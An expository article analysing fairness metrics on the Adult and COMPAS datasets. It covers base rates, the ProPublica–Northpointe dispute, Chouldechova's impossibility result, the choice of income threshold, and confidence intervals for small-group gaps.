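| Sex, race, age | Yes | Yes |
| National origin | Country of birth only | No |
| Ethnic origin | No | Only "Hispanic", as a race |
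| Marital status | Yes | No |
| Religion | No | No |
| Disability | No | No |
| Sexual orientation, gender identity | No | No |
| Language | No | No |
| Political opinion | No | No |
| Genetic features | No | No |

US lending law forbids discrimination by marital status, but most papers on Adult give that column to the model as an ordinary feature instead of treating it as protected. Several human rights documents protect people against discrimination by property or wealth, but Adult can hardly be used to study this because income is what the model predicts.

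The same grounds are missing from many other datasets. Simson and colleagues found no column for religion, belief or opinion in any of 36 datasets. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but none of the experiments they reviewed used those columns as protected attributes. EU privacy law, which restricts the use of data on religion and health, is part of the reason. Race is a poor substitute for religion. For example, the standard behind Adult counts people of Middle Eastern or North African descent as white, so a comparison by race would not reveal that a model treated Muslims among them badly.

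Whether a group is disadvantaged in the data is a separate question, and the answer depends on the label. Women are disadvantaged in Adult but advantaged in COMPAS. Asian people belong to the toolkit's unprivileged group in Adult, although they have the high-income label slightly more often than white people. A paper that calls a group "protected" should therefore specify whether the term refers to the group's legal position or its rate of favourable outcomes.

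### Why researchers use two groups, and the objections

The simplest reason for using only two groups is that many methods and metrics require it. With two groups there is one difference in rates, but with four groups there are six and with six groups there are fifteen, and the researcher must decide whether to report the largest, the average or all of them. The decision-tree method that subtracts one group's rate from the other's can't handle more than two groups. Using two groups also makes it easier to compare a new method with published results, and Delobelle and colleagues mention earlier practice as one reason for their choice. For COMPAS, another reason is that the public argument was about black and white defendants.

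Rates for small groups are unstable. With eleven Native American defendants, one person more or less moves the rate by nine percentage points. This is a reason to leave a group out of the reported comparison, but a researcher can still keep its members in the training data. Small size also doesn't explain dropping the Hispanic defendants, who outnumber the 482 white women in the same file.

Simson and colleagues object that dropping minorities in research makes it seem normal to do the same in real systems, where a model has to give every applicant or defendant some prediction. A researcher who drops a group also can't find out whether the model treats it badly. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), a law review article, is about disparate impact on Hispanic people, which nobody could study in a file containing only black and white defendants. Dropping Hispanic people also removes subgroups such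 as Hispanic women.

Authors sometimes write that they use two groups only for "notational convenience", implying that the method would work for more. Simson and colleagues want them to state whether it does. Some methods are easy to extend. For example, Jo and colleagues add a constraint for every pair of groups, so that no two differ by more than a chosen limit. If a method needs one privileged and one unprivileged group, its success on black and white defendants is no evidence that it would work for the other four groups in the COMPAS data.

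## How base rates shape the measured gaps

A model that got every label right would still have a demographic parity difference on both datasets, because the share of each group it predicted as 1 would equal that group's base rate. In Adult, about 30% of men and 11% of women have the high-income label, so the gap would be 19 percentage points. In the two-year COMPAS file, 51.4% of black defendants and 39.4% of white defendants had a new arrest, so the gap would be 12.1 points.

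A model that makes no mistakes has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups, so its equal opportunity and equalized odds differences are both zero. Its demographic parity difference, however, equals the gap in base rates between the groups.

A perfect model would have to make mistakes to reach demographic parity. On Adult, it would make the fewest by leaving the men's predictions alone, since there are twice as many men, and predicting a high income for another 19 of every 100 women. Women are a third of the rows, so at least 6% of all predictions would be wrong, and no model with a zero gap can be more than about 94% accurate. The same calculation for black and white defendants in the two-year COMPAS file gives a ceiling of about 95%. Actual models already make far more mistakes than this, and they can sometimes close the gap by exchanging one mistake for another,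 so they may lose less accuracy.

A real model's gap can also be much larger than the base-rate gap. The COMPAS score flags 58.8% of black defendants and 34.8% of white defendants as medium or high risk, a gap of 24 points, which is twice the perfect model's gap. A cut-off can widen the gap even when the score is accurate. If everyone in one group has a 60% risk and everyone in another has a 40% risk, a cut-off at 50% flags the whole first group and nobody in the second, turning a 20-point gap in base rates into a 100-point gap in predictions.

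### Why the error rates can't all be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected a group's base rate p with its false positive rate (FPR), false negative rate (FNR) and positive predictive value (PPV) in one equation. The 3,696 black defendants in the two-year file can serve to derive it:

1. The base rate is 0.514, so 1,901 people had a new arrest and 1,795 did not.
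2. The false negative rate is 0.280, so the tool flagged the other 72% of those 1,901 people. That makes 1,369 true positives.
3. The positive predictive value is 0.630. For every true positive there are therefore (1 − 0.630)/0.630 = 0.588 false positives, or 805 in all.
4. Dividing the 805 false positives by the 1,795 people without a new arrest gives a false positive rate of 0.448.

With symbols in place of the numbers, the four steps become:

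FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The published counts for both groups satisfy it:

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | Product (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.448 |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.235 |

The equation follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any model on any data. If two groups have different base rates and a model has the same positive predictive value in both, the groups can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The only exception is a model that produces no false positives.

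The difference in base rates accounts for most, but not all, of the gap in false positive rates in COMPAS. If both groups had the positive predictive value (0.61) and false negative rate (0.37) of the whole file, the false positive rates would be 0.42 for black defendants and 0.26 for white defendants, a gap of 16 percentage points. The actual gap is 21 points.

Closing the gap in false positive rates would open one in false negative rates. If both groups had a false positive rate of 0.32 and a positive predictive value of 0.61, the tool would miss 52% of the black defendants who had a new arrest and 21% of the white ones, reversing the present gap. The score would also have to become more accurate for white defendants and less accurate for black defendants. Because the base rates differ, the groups must differ on at least one of these three measures, but there is some choice about which.

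### How ProPublica and Northpointe reached opposite verdicts

ProPublica compared error rates, and the company that sells COMPAS compared predictive values. Both calculated correctly, from the same table.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, but flagged (ProPublica) | 45% | 23% |
| New arrest, but not flagged (ProPublica) | 28% | 48% |
| Flagged, but no new arrest (Northpointe) | 37% | 41% |
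| Not flagged, but a new arrest (Northpointe) | 35% | 29% |

In the first two rows, the tool is much harder on black defendants. In the last two, the groups are fairly close, and the differences, if anything, favour black defendants. A flagged black defendant is slightly more likely to have a new arrest than a flagged white one.

Northpointe called the pattern ProPublica reported "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. A small example supports this claim. Each of two groups has 100 people, all with either a 60% or a 20% risk. The proportions differ between the groups, and the tool flags everyone with a 60% risk.

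| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 60% risk, all flagged | 60 | 20 |
| People at 20% risk, none flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Base rate | 44% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 24 of 56 (43%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| False negative rate | 8 of 44 (18%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

The tool gives the same rating to any two people with the same risk, but both error rates still show the pattern ProPublica found, in a more extreme form. A gap in error rates alone therefore does not show that a tool rates equally risky people differently. ProPublica acknowledged that a group with more re-arrests would be expected to receive more higher-risk ratings, but said this was "not the whole story".

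ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* offers three further arguments, the first of which concerns the cut-off. Northpointe objected that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false positive rates. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the rates fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, and it described the disparity as starker. The ratio between the rates did rise, from about two to about three, but the difference, which most benchmark papers report, fell from 21 percentage points to 11.

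The second argument rests on a statistical model. After adjusting for earlier crimes, age, sex and later re-arrest, ProPublica found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. Including re-arrest in the model does not settle the base-rate objection, because adjusting for the outcome does not adjust for the risk beforehand. In groups A and B, people with the same outcome also have different chances of being flagged, although the tool ignores the group. Earlier crimes and age capture part of the earlier risk, and the remaining 45% could come from unfair treatment or from questionnaire answers that ProPublica didn't have.

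Third, ProPublica calculated likelihood ratios, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. They are 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score "is more likely to recidivate" than a black defendant with one, but its own table gives 59% and 63%. A likelihood ratio measures how much a rating changes the odds of a new arrest, and the result also depends on the odds at the start:

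PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × (1 − FNR)/FPR

Multiplying the base-rate odds of reoffending by the rating's likelihood ratio gives the odds of reoffending among defendants who received that rating. For white defendants this is 0.649 × 2.23 = 1.45, or a probability of 59%. For black defendants it is 1.059 × 1.61 = 1.70, or 63%. The rating carries more information about white defendants, which is a legitimate criticism of the tool, but their probability is still lower because they start from a lower base rate.

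ProPublica's follow-up article, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, contains a similar slip. It reports that white defendants with a low-risk label were far more likely to face new charges than black defendants with comparably low scores, but the table has 29% for white defendants and 35% for black defendants. This confuses the share of low-risk people who had a new arrest with the share of people with a new arrest who had a low-risk label.

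The error rates still matter to defendants. The false positive rate measures how often the tool flags people who would not be rearrested, and a defendant who is one of those people has good reason to care about it. Northpointe dismissed the error rates as of no practical use to people working in criminal justice, presumably because a judge looking at a score can't know whether the defendant will be rearrested. A judge can use the predictive value.

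Chouldechova's paper shows how to calculate the harm. If every flagged defendant gets one penalty and everyone else gets a lighter one, the gap in average penalty between black and white defendants with the same outcome equals the difference between the two penalties times the difference in how often the tool flags these two groups. For example, if a court detained flagged defendants for 30 days and released the others at once, black defendants with no later arrest would spend an average of 13.5 days in jail, and white defendants with no later arrest would spend 7. Black defendants would spend those extra 6.5 days in jail even if base rates explain the gap.

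Several groups of researchers worked on the dispute at the same time. Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues downloaded ProPublica's data hoping to fix the problem, but instead proved a version of the conflict for scores that are probabilities. Nathan Srebro, who co-wrote the paper that proposed equalized odds, favored ProPublica's measure, arguing that without equal error rates one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty".

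Chouldechova also tried changing how the scores translate into ratings, so that the ratings were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. The follow-up article reports that the positive predictive value stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants. The 69% is close to the equation's prediction of about 70% for a group with the black base rate and the white error rates. By Northpointe's standard, the change made the ratings less fair, because the same rating would then mean a 59% chance of a new arrest for a white defendant and a 69% chance for a black defendant.

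ProPublica was right about the errors and who bears them, but these errors don't prove unequal treatment, as Northpointe argued. The equation doesn't determine which measure a court should care about. It also takes the base rates as given, although they are calculated from arrests and may partly reflect policing.

### The same check on the corrected file

Barenstein repeated the analysis by race after removing the people ProPublica had kept in the file because of its cutoff error. The table uses the counts in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. Gaps are in percentage points, and a minus sign means the white rate is higher.

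| | Two-year file: black, white | Gap | Corrected file: black, white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4%, 39.4% | 12.1 | 42.8%, 30.2% | 12.6 |
| Share flagged | 58.8%, 34.8% | 24.0 | 56.5%, 31.8% | 24.7 |
| False positive rate | 44.8%, 23.5% | 21.4 | 44.8%, 23.5% | 21.4 |
| False negative rate | 28.0%, 47.7% | −19.7 | 27.9%, 48.8% | −20.9 |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0%, 59.1% | 3.8 | 54.6%, 48.6% | 6.0 |
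| Accuracy | 63.8%, 67.0% | −3.2 | 62.4%, 68.9% | −6.5 |

The equation still holds. For black defendants it becomes 0.749 × 0.831 × 0.721 = 0.448, and for white defendants 0.433 × 1.058 × 0.512 = 0.235. The lower base rate makes the first factor smaller than before, the lower predictive value makes the second larger, and the two changes almost exactly cancel.

ProPublica's two measures barely change in the corrected file. Northpointe's argument gets weaker, because it relied on the groups having similar predictive values and accuracy, and both gaps grow by more than half. Fewer than half of the flagged white defendants in the corrected file had a new arrest.

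The correction barely changes accuracy for all defendants together (65.4% and 65.8%), because opposite changes for black and white defendants cancel out, but those changes double the accuracy gap between the two groups. Everyone the correction removes had a new arrest. The tool flags 72% of black defendants who had a new arrest, which is better than its average accuracy for black defendants, so removing such people lowers that average. It flags only about half of white defendants who had a new arrest, which is worse than its average accuracy for white defendants, so removing them raises that average.

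A benchmark paper would therefore get nearly the same equalized odds gap for the COMPAS score from either file, but different racial gaps in predictive values or accuracy. For a newly trained model, even the error rates may differ between the files, because the model learns from different labels.

### Where $50,000 falls in Adult

In Adult, each group's base rate is the share of its members with incomes above a threshold, so it depends on an arbitrary choice of threshold. According to Ding and colleagues, the median income in 1994 was $26,000, and the $50,000 threshold was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th among black people and the 89th among women. Only about one in eight black people and one in nine women were above it.

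This makes accuracy look better for those two groups than for everyone else. Ding and colleagues trained a standard logistic regression that was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate on black people and 92.7% accurate on women. They note that this is unusual, because models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. It happens here because always answering "no" is already correct for 89% of women. The table compares that baseline with the logistic regression, using an accuracy for men calculated from the other figures.

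| | Always "no" | Logistic regression | Share of mistakes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% | about 37% |
| Men | 70% | about 81% | about 38% |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% | about 33% |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% | about 30% |

By the measure in the last column, the model learned slightly less about women than about men, although its accuracy on women is more than 11 points higher. A model can also have high accuracy on women overall and still perform badly on high-income women. This model misclassifies 7.3% of women, and 10.9% of women have the high-income label. If all the errors were missed high incomes, the model would miss two thirds of high-income women.

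### What happens when the threshold moves

Ding and colleagues used the dollar incomes in their rebuilt version of Adult to vary the threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each value they relabelled everyone, trained an ordinary model on 32,094 people and tested it on 13,755. The model consisted of gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees in which each one corrects the mistakes of those before it. They measured its accuracy, its demographic parity difference and its equal opportunity difference, and then applied three mitigation methods:

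- Zemel and colleagues' method, which replaces each record with a new representation before training.
- An in-processing method by Agarwal and colleagues, known as exponentiated gradient. It trains the model repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the mistakes that contribute to the gap.
- A post-processing method by Hardt, Price and Srebro, which adjusts the finished model's predictions separately for each group.

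All three methods aimed at demographic parity. In a second round, the last two aimed at equal opportunity instead, which Zemel and colleagues' method can't do without changes.

The ordinary model's accuracy and both of its gaps varied substantially with the threshold. Removing either gap reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000 than near $50,000. The conflict between the two criteria also changed. When the in-processing method enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity difference grew steadily as the threshold rose. At high thresholds, few people had label 1, so wide confidence intervals made the methods hard to compare on equal opportunity. Ding and colleagues conclude that in many cases the usual threshold "understates and misrepresents the broader picture".

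Base rates alone can produce most of this pattern. The table uses an example with 200 men and 100 women, roughly Adult's proportions, and a model that has access to everyone's income but must predict 1 for the same share of each group. That share equals the fraction of all 300 people whose income is above the threshold. The shares in the table are invented, though those for $50,000 are close to Adult's.

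| Threshold | Men above | Women above | Gap before | Accuracy lost | Equal opportunity difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 94% | 88% | 6 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| $25,000 | 65% | 35% | 30 points | 13 points | 15 points |
| $50,000 | 30% | 12% | 18 points | 8 points | 20 points |
| $70,000 | 12% | 3% | 9 points | 4 points | 25 points |

At $50,000, for example, 72 of the 300 people are above the threshold, so the model must predict 1 for 24% of each group. It predicts 1 for all 12 high-income women and for 12 women below the threshold. Among the men, it predicts 1 for 48 of the 60 with high incomes and misses the other 12. It makes 24 mistakes in 300 predictions, and its true positive rate is 100% for women and 80% for men.

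The gap between men and women is largest at middle income thresholds because nearly everyone earns more than a very low threshold and almost no one earns more than a very high one. The accuracy lost by enforcing demographic parity rises and falls with this gap. The equal opportunity difference depends instead on the ratio between the groups' rates, which keeps growing as the threshold rises. Men are about twice as likely as women to earn more than $25,000 and four times as likely to earn more than $70,000. When a paper enforces demographic parity on Adult and reports a modest loss of accuracy, that result therefore depends on both the method and the threshold.

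The comparison between the three methods is less conclusive than the effect of the threshold. Ding and colleagues tuned Zemel and colleagues' method at the $50,000 threshold and kept those settings at all the others, where it may have done worse than it would have if retuned. They used the standard settings for the other two methods throughout.

### An accounting identity for accuracy and unfairness

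Chouldechova's equation shows that certain gaps can't all be zero. Elzayn and Goldin derived a companion result in January 2026 for how large the gaps must be in total. It applies to a score that is calibrated overall, so that among all people with a score of 0.3, for instance, 30% have label 1. Their identity adds up two kinds of unfairness:

- Imbalance (δ_B) is the average difference in score between two groups among people with the same label. It corresponds to ProPublica's complaint.
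- Miscalibration (δ_C) is the average difference between the groups in how often people with the same score have label 1. It corresponds to the standard Northpointe used in its defence.

Both averages give more weight to labels or scores that many people share and where the two groups are well mixed. If G = 1 marks one group and Y is the label, the identity is:

δ_B + δ_C = mean squared error × [P(G = 1 | Y = 1) − P(G = 1 | Y = 0)]

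The mean squared error is the average squared distance between score and label. The bracketed term is the group's share among people with label 1 minus its share among people with label 0. It is zero when the base rates are equal. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

They also give a version for yes-or-no predictions, and the counts above are enough to calculate it for the COMPAS score. Each flagged defendant gets the value 0.62, the share of flagged people who had a new arrest, and everyone else gets 0.32. Black defendants are 66% of the people with a new arrest and 55% of those without one. The values are slightly different in the corrected file.

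| | Two-year file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.226 | 0.215 |
| Difference in black share | 0.116 | 0.129 |
| Total (product of the unrounded figures) | 0.0263 | 0.0278 |
| Part from unequal error rates | 0.0147 | 0.0143 |
| Part from unequal predictive values | 0.0116 | 0.0134 |

By this measure, a little over half of the unfairness in the two-year file is a difference in error rates, the kind ProPublica found. The rest is a difference in predictive values, which Northpointe regarded as small. In the corrected file, the two parts are nearly equal.

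In Adult, women are about 15% of the people with the high-income label and 39% of the rest. This 24-point difference is twice the one in COMPAS, so a model with the same mean squared error on both datasets would have about twice the budget on Adult. But models predict income more accurately than re-arrest, which makes the budgets differ by less.

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS, Adult and two other datasets. In the first experiment, they trained four types of model, starting with a single feature and adding more. As the models became more accurate, total unfairness fell toward zero on every dataset and stayed close to the predicted line, as expected, because the identity follows from algebra. More informatively, the split between imbalance and miscalibration kept shifting as they added features, and one of the two sometimes changed direction.

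The second experiment applied mitigation methods from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, along with a logistic regression that penalised imbalance directly. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other. They also tended to lower accuracy, which made the total larger. Strengthening the penalty reduced imbalance but increased miscalibration and the budget. When the penalty covered only people with label 1, as in equal opportunity, the gap among people with label 0 also narrowed on some datasets. On COMPAS, that gap moved so far that it changed sign.

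Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements rather than competing goals. This is true of their total, but unfairness in one direction cancels out unfairness in the other, so a small total can hide two large gaps, as they point out. The total also gives miscalibration the same weight as imbalance. A model that gave every defendant the same score would have no gap in error rates, but in the two-year file its total would be 0.0289, all of it from miscalibration. The COMPAS rating's total is 0.0263, only 9% lower. By this measure the same-score model is less fair than COMPAS, but someone who cares mainly about error rates would probably not agree.

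The total does not include demographic parity, but a step in the proof applies to it. If a score is calibrated overall, the gap in base rates equals the gap in average scores plus the miscalibration, with the miscalibration divided by the variance of group membership to put it on the same scale. If the score is also calibrated within each group, the miscalibration is zero and the gap in average scores equals the gap in base rates. That gap is 12.1 points between black and white defendants in the two-year file and 19 points between men and women in Adult. If a method makes the average scores equal, the scaled miscalibration equals the entire gap in base rates.

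## Group size and the uncertainty of measured gaps

In the two-year file, the COMPAS score's false positive rate is 21.4 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants. This gap would have been somewhat larger or smaller if Broward County had arrested a slightly different set of people in 2013 and 2014. It also changes when a researcher measures it only on the 20% or 30% of the file held back for testing. How much it can change depends on the size of the cell more than on the size of the whole file. A cell is the set of people a metric counts, who share a group and, for most metrics, a label.

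### From the whole file to the cell

A model's true positive rate for black women in Adult is the share of high-income black women in the test set whom it classifies correctly. *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks* (2022) gives the number of women in Adult's complete rows by race and income label. The last column shows how many high-income women a random 30% test set would contain on average.

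| Women in Adult | Up to $50,000 | Above $50,000 | Above $50,000, in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10,428 | 1,455 | 437 |
| Black | 1,958 | 126 | 38 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 371 | 65 | 20 |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 152 | 14 | 4 |
| Other | 117 | 9 | 3 |

A dataset with more than 45,000 complete rows therefore provides 38 people for this question, and each person changes the true positive rate by 2.6 percentage points. If the model correctly classifies half of them, the margin of error is about ±16 points. For men it would be about ±2 points, because the test set would contain almost 2,900 men with the high-income label.

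Groups shrink quickly when researchers combine attributes. *Intersectional Fairness* (2023) divides Adult by sex, race, age and marital status, with only two values for each. The 16 resulting groups average 3,052 people, but the smallest has 228. Selecting by label or splitting the data would reduce these counts further.

COMPAS has fewer people but more balanced labels, so its main cells are still fairly large. These are the counts for the two-year file from the appendix of *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*:

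| | No new arrest | New arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1,795 | 1,901 |
| White defendants | 1,488 | 966 |

Dividing racial groups by sex makes them much smaller. *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias* (2020) uses a version of COMPAS with 6,167 people, of whom 480 are white women, and keeps a fifth of the data for testing. The test set would therefore include about 96 white women. If police re-arrested 35% of them, the same rate as for all women in the file, the true positive rate for white women would be based on about 34 people.

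### The margin of error of ProPublica's main finding

The standard error measures how far an estimate from a random sample typically falls from the true value. For a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ people, it is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

For the gap in false positive rates, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The tool flagged 805 of the 1,795 black defendants without a new arrest (0.448) and 349 of the 1,488 white ones (0.235). The gap is 0.214.
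2. The first term under the root is 0.448 × 0.552 / 1,795 = 0.000138, and the second is 0.235 × 0.765 / 1,488 = 0.000121.
3. The square root of their sum is 0.016.
4. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 0.18 to 0.25.

A random 30% test set has about 538 and 446 people in these two cells, which raises the standard error to 0.029 and extends the interval to almost 0.06 either way. The table gives the same calculation for ProPublica's other measure and for Northpointe's, in percentage points.

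| | Gap | Margin, whole file | Margin, 30% test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 21.4 | ±3.2 | ±5.8 |
| False negative rate | −19.7 | ±3.7 | ±6.8 |
| Positive predictive value | 3.8 | ±3.9 | ±7.1 |

ProPublica's two gaps are far too large to be due to sampling error, even on the smaller test set. However, the margins of error cover only sampling error. They are based on the assumption that the defendants are a random sample from a larger pool of similar people, and they do not account for mismatched records or crimes that never led to an arrest.

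The evidence for a gap in predictive values is borderline. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compute a confidence interval for the gap by giving each defendant a weight. The interval contains the gaps that can be produced with only slightly uneven weights. They report an interval of 1.8 to 5.8 points and conclude that the gap is significant because the interval excludes zero. But that is the width one gets by counting only the uncertainty in the rate for black defendants and treating the rate for white defendants as exact. The white rate comes from only 854 flagged people, so it is uncertain too. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates gives an interval from almost exactly zero to 7.7 points.

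In the file corrected for ProPublica's cutoff error, the gap is 6.0 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.4. The interval is wider because the file is smaller, but it excludes zero.

### Comparing two methods on the same people

In a benchmark paper, researchers usually test whether a new method has a smaller gap than an old one. If they tested each method on its own random sample, the difference between the gaps would include the uncertainty of both. With two 30% samples of the COMPAS file, the margin of error for the difference between the false positive gaps would be about 8 points.

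Testing both methods on the same people is often much more precise than testing them on separate samples, because defendants whom both methods flag, or neither flags, add nothing to the difference between the methods. For each group, the standard error of the change in its rate is roughly the square root of the number of changed predictions, divided by the number of people in the cell.

Suppose a new method reduces the false positive gap by 10 black defendants out of 538, or 1.9 points. It could do so in either of these ways:

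| Among people without a new arrest | Many changes | Few changes |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants: flags removed, added | 25, 15 | 12, 2 |
| White defendants: flags removed, added | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Reduction in the gap | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 95% interval | −1.2 to 4.9 | 0.5 to 3.2 |

A reduction in the gap could easily be luck if many predictions changed and most of the changes cancelled out, but the same reduction is distinguishable from zero if few predictions changed. Readers can't tell which happened from the two gaps alone, so authors should also report the interval for the difference between them, or at least the number of changed predictions.

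A small group also makes it harder to choose among many models. Kher and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much a procedure loses by using inferior models while it tries them out one case at a time. The main fairness term in that limit grows as the smaller group's share shrinks. When Adult is split into white and non-white people, the smaller share is 14.6%, and the term is almost twice as large as it would be for two equal groups.

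### What a split leaves of 31 Asian defendants

The usual 6,172-person COMPAS file contains 31 Asian defendants, and the tool rated seven of them as high risk. A random 30% test set would contain about nine of the 31. The number of high-risk people among the nine depends entirely on the draw:

| High-risk people among the nine | Share | How often this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6% of splits |
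| 1 | 11% | 26% |
| 2 | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | 33% | 23% |
| 4 or more | 44% or more | 9% |

The tool flags 33% of white defendants. Depending on the split, it could appear to flag Asian defendants much less often than white defendants, equally often or much more often, even though the scores don't change. A false positive rate would be even less reliable, because it would exclude any of the nine Asian defendants in the split who had a new arrest. Averaging over many splits would bring the rate back to seven out of 31 Asian defendants, which is still a weak basis for any general claim about this group.

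### Tests that adapt to group size

Many audits call a model unfair if a gap exceeds a fixed limit, such as 0.1, whatever the size of the group. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes two opposite mistakes that result: false alarms in small groups and missed gaps in large ones. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, replace the fixed limit with a test for whether the interval excludes zero. They compare each group's share of favourable predictions with the share among everyone else, and choose between two ways of calculating the interval:

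- If there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable predictions both inside and outside the group, they use a large-sample formula like the one above, known as a Wald interval.
- If any of the four counts is below 30, they use a Bayesian interval. They start from a prior that treats all combinations of the four proportions as equally likely, update it with the actual counts, draw many plausible combinations and keep the middle 95% of the resulting gaps.

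The table shows why the small groups need separate treatment. It gives both intervals for four groups from an Adult test set.

| Group | People | Wald interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
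| Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

The model predicted a low income for both of the girls, so their rate of high-income predictions is zero and the Wald formula gives an interval of zero width. This is narrower than the interval for 1,522 black people, even though a sample of two gives far less information about the rate.

The bootstrap fails here in the same way. It redraws the test set many times with replacement and records how much the gap varies, but redrawing from two identical predictions always gives the same result. The R package *Fairmetrics* (2025) adds bootstrap intervals to fairness metrics. Fairlearn supports them too, according to Ferrara and colleagues, so *Fairmetrics* overstates the problem when it argues that existing tools give only single figures. These intervals work well only for groups of reasonable size.

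The Bayesian interval is better for very small groups, but it depends on the prior. For the two girls, it excludes the observed gap of about −0.198 because the prior pulls their rate toward one half. When Ferrara and colleagues used priors based on the training data, the interval shrank to roughly −0.24 to 0.04. The prior largely determines the interval for a group of two people but hardly matters for the two larger groups.

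Some groups are too small for the test to detect a disadvantage, even if every member receives the unfavourable prediction. If a model gives that prediction to 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members. In the Adult test set, the model predicts a low income for about 80% of people, so the minimum is 16.

#### Which gaps remain

Ferrara and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on 20 random splits of each dataset, holding back a third of the people for testing. On both datasets, some small groups had gaps beyond the fixed limit of 0.1 that the size-adaptive test did not find significant. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed limit would have signalled unfairness in about half of the splits, while the size-adaptive test found no significant gap in any of them. On Adult, a large group also had a significant gap below 0.1. Significance alone does not show that so small a gap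 matters, because a large enough group makes almost any difference significant.

The test found 1,097 significant gaps on Adult over the 20 splits, or about 55 per split. Counting all combinations, race, age and sex define at most 89 groups in this setup, so most of them had a significant gap. But the groups overlap heavily, so a gap for women will usually reappear for white women and for women between 40 and 65.

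*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) applies the same kind of test to true positive rates. It also corrects for the number of groups, because testing 200 groups at the 5% level would produce about ten false alarms even if no gap existed. The counts are averages over ten splits.

| | Test set | Groups tested | Significant gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | about 40,700 people | 221 | 61 |
| COMPAS (black and white defendants only) | about 2,480 people | 35 | 27 |
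| German Credit | 500 people | 31 | 0.3 |

The gaps on Adult and COMPAS are therefore statistically significant for many groups. German Credit has only 500 people spread over 31 overlapping groups, so even a substantial gap could go undetected, and the near-zero count doesn't show that a model trained on it is fair. The proportions for Adult and COMPAS aren't comparable with each other, because the Adult experiment divides people by four attributes, which creates many more tiny groups.

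The same paper turns the test into a mitigation method. It measures unfairness as the distance from zero to the nearest end of the interval, or as zero if the interval contains zero. A gap of 21 points with an interval from 16 to 27 counts as 16, and a gap of 10 points with an interval from −4 to 24 counts as zero. During training, the method mainly penalises gaps that exceed a similar threshold.

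On Adult, the method halved the average measure at a logarithmic loss of 0.383, while a penalty that ignores uncertainty had a loss of 0.411 for the same reduction. On German Credit, removing the threshold raised the loss from about 0.53 to 0.69, the loss of a model that gives everyone a 50% chance. The model lost its accuracy because the penalty removed differences that were mostly noise. However, a real gap in a small group can also stay below the threshold, and the method then does little to reduce it.

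### Sample, split and training run

A measured gap can change for three reasons even if the method stays the same:

- The sample. Another two years of arrests, or another 49,000 survey respondents, would give different rates.
- The split. The people in the test set differ from one random division of the file to the next, and so do those the model learns from.
- The training run. Many models start from random settings and process the data in random order, so training twice on identical data can produce different predictions.

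The COMPAS score needs no training by the researcher, so it can be used to separate the uncertainty due to the random choice of test set from that due to the limited size of the file. The standard error of the false positive gap on a 30% test set was 0.029. The choice of test set contributed 0.025 and the size of the file 0.016, which combine through their squares (0.025² + 0.016² ≈ 0.029²). Averaging over hundreds of splits removes the first part but not the second, because every split reuses the same defendants.

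Papers often blur this distinction. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* averages 300 runs on COMPAS, from 100 splits with three random starts each, and reports a standard error of 0.0007 for the loss. This error measures how precisely the average is known for these 4,966 people, and a different set of defendants could easily change the result by much more. The paper notes that runs on the same split aren't independent, and reports that the ranking of methods stayed the same after averaging them. A study that uses one split and changes only the random start would show even less variation, which might make its results look more precise than they are.

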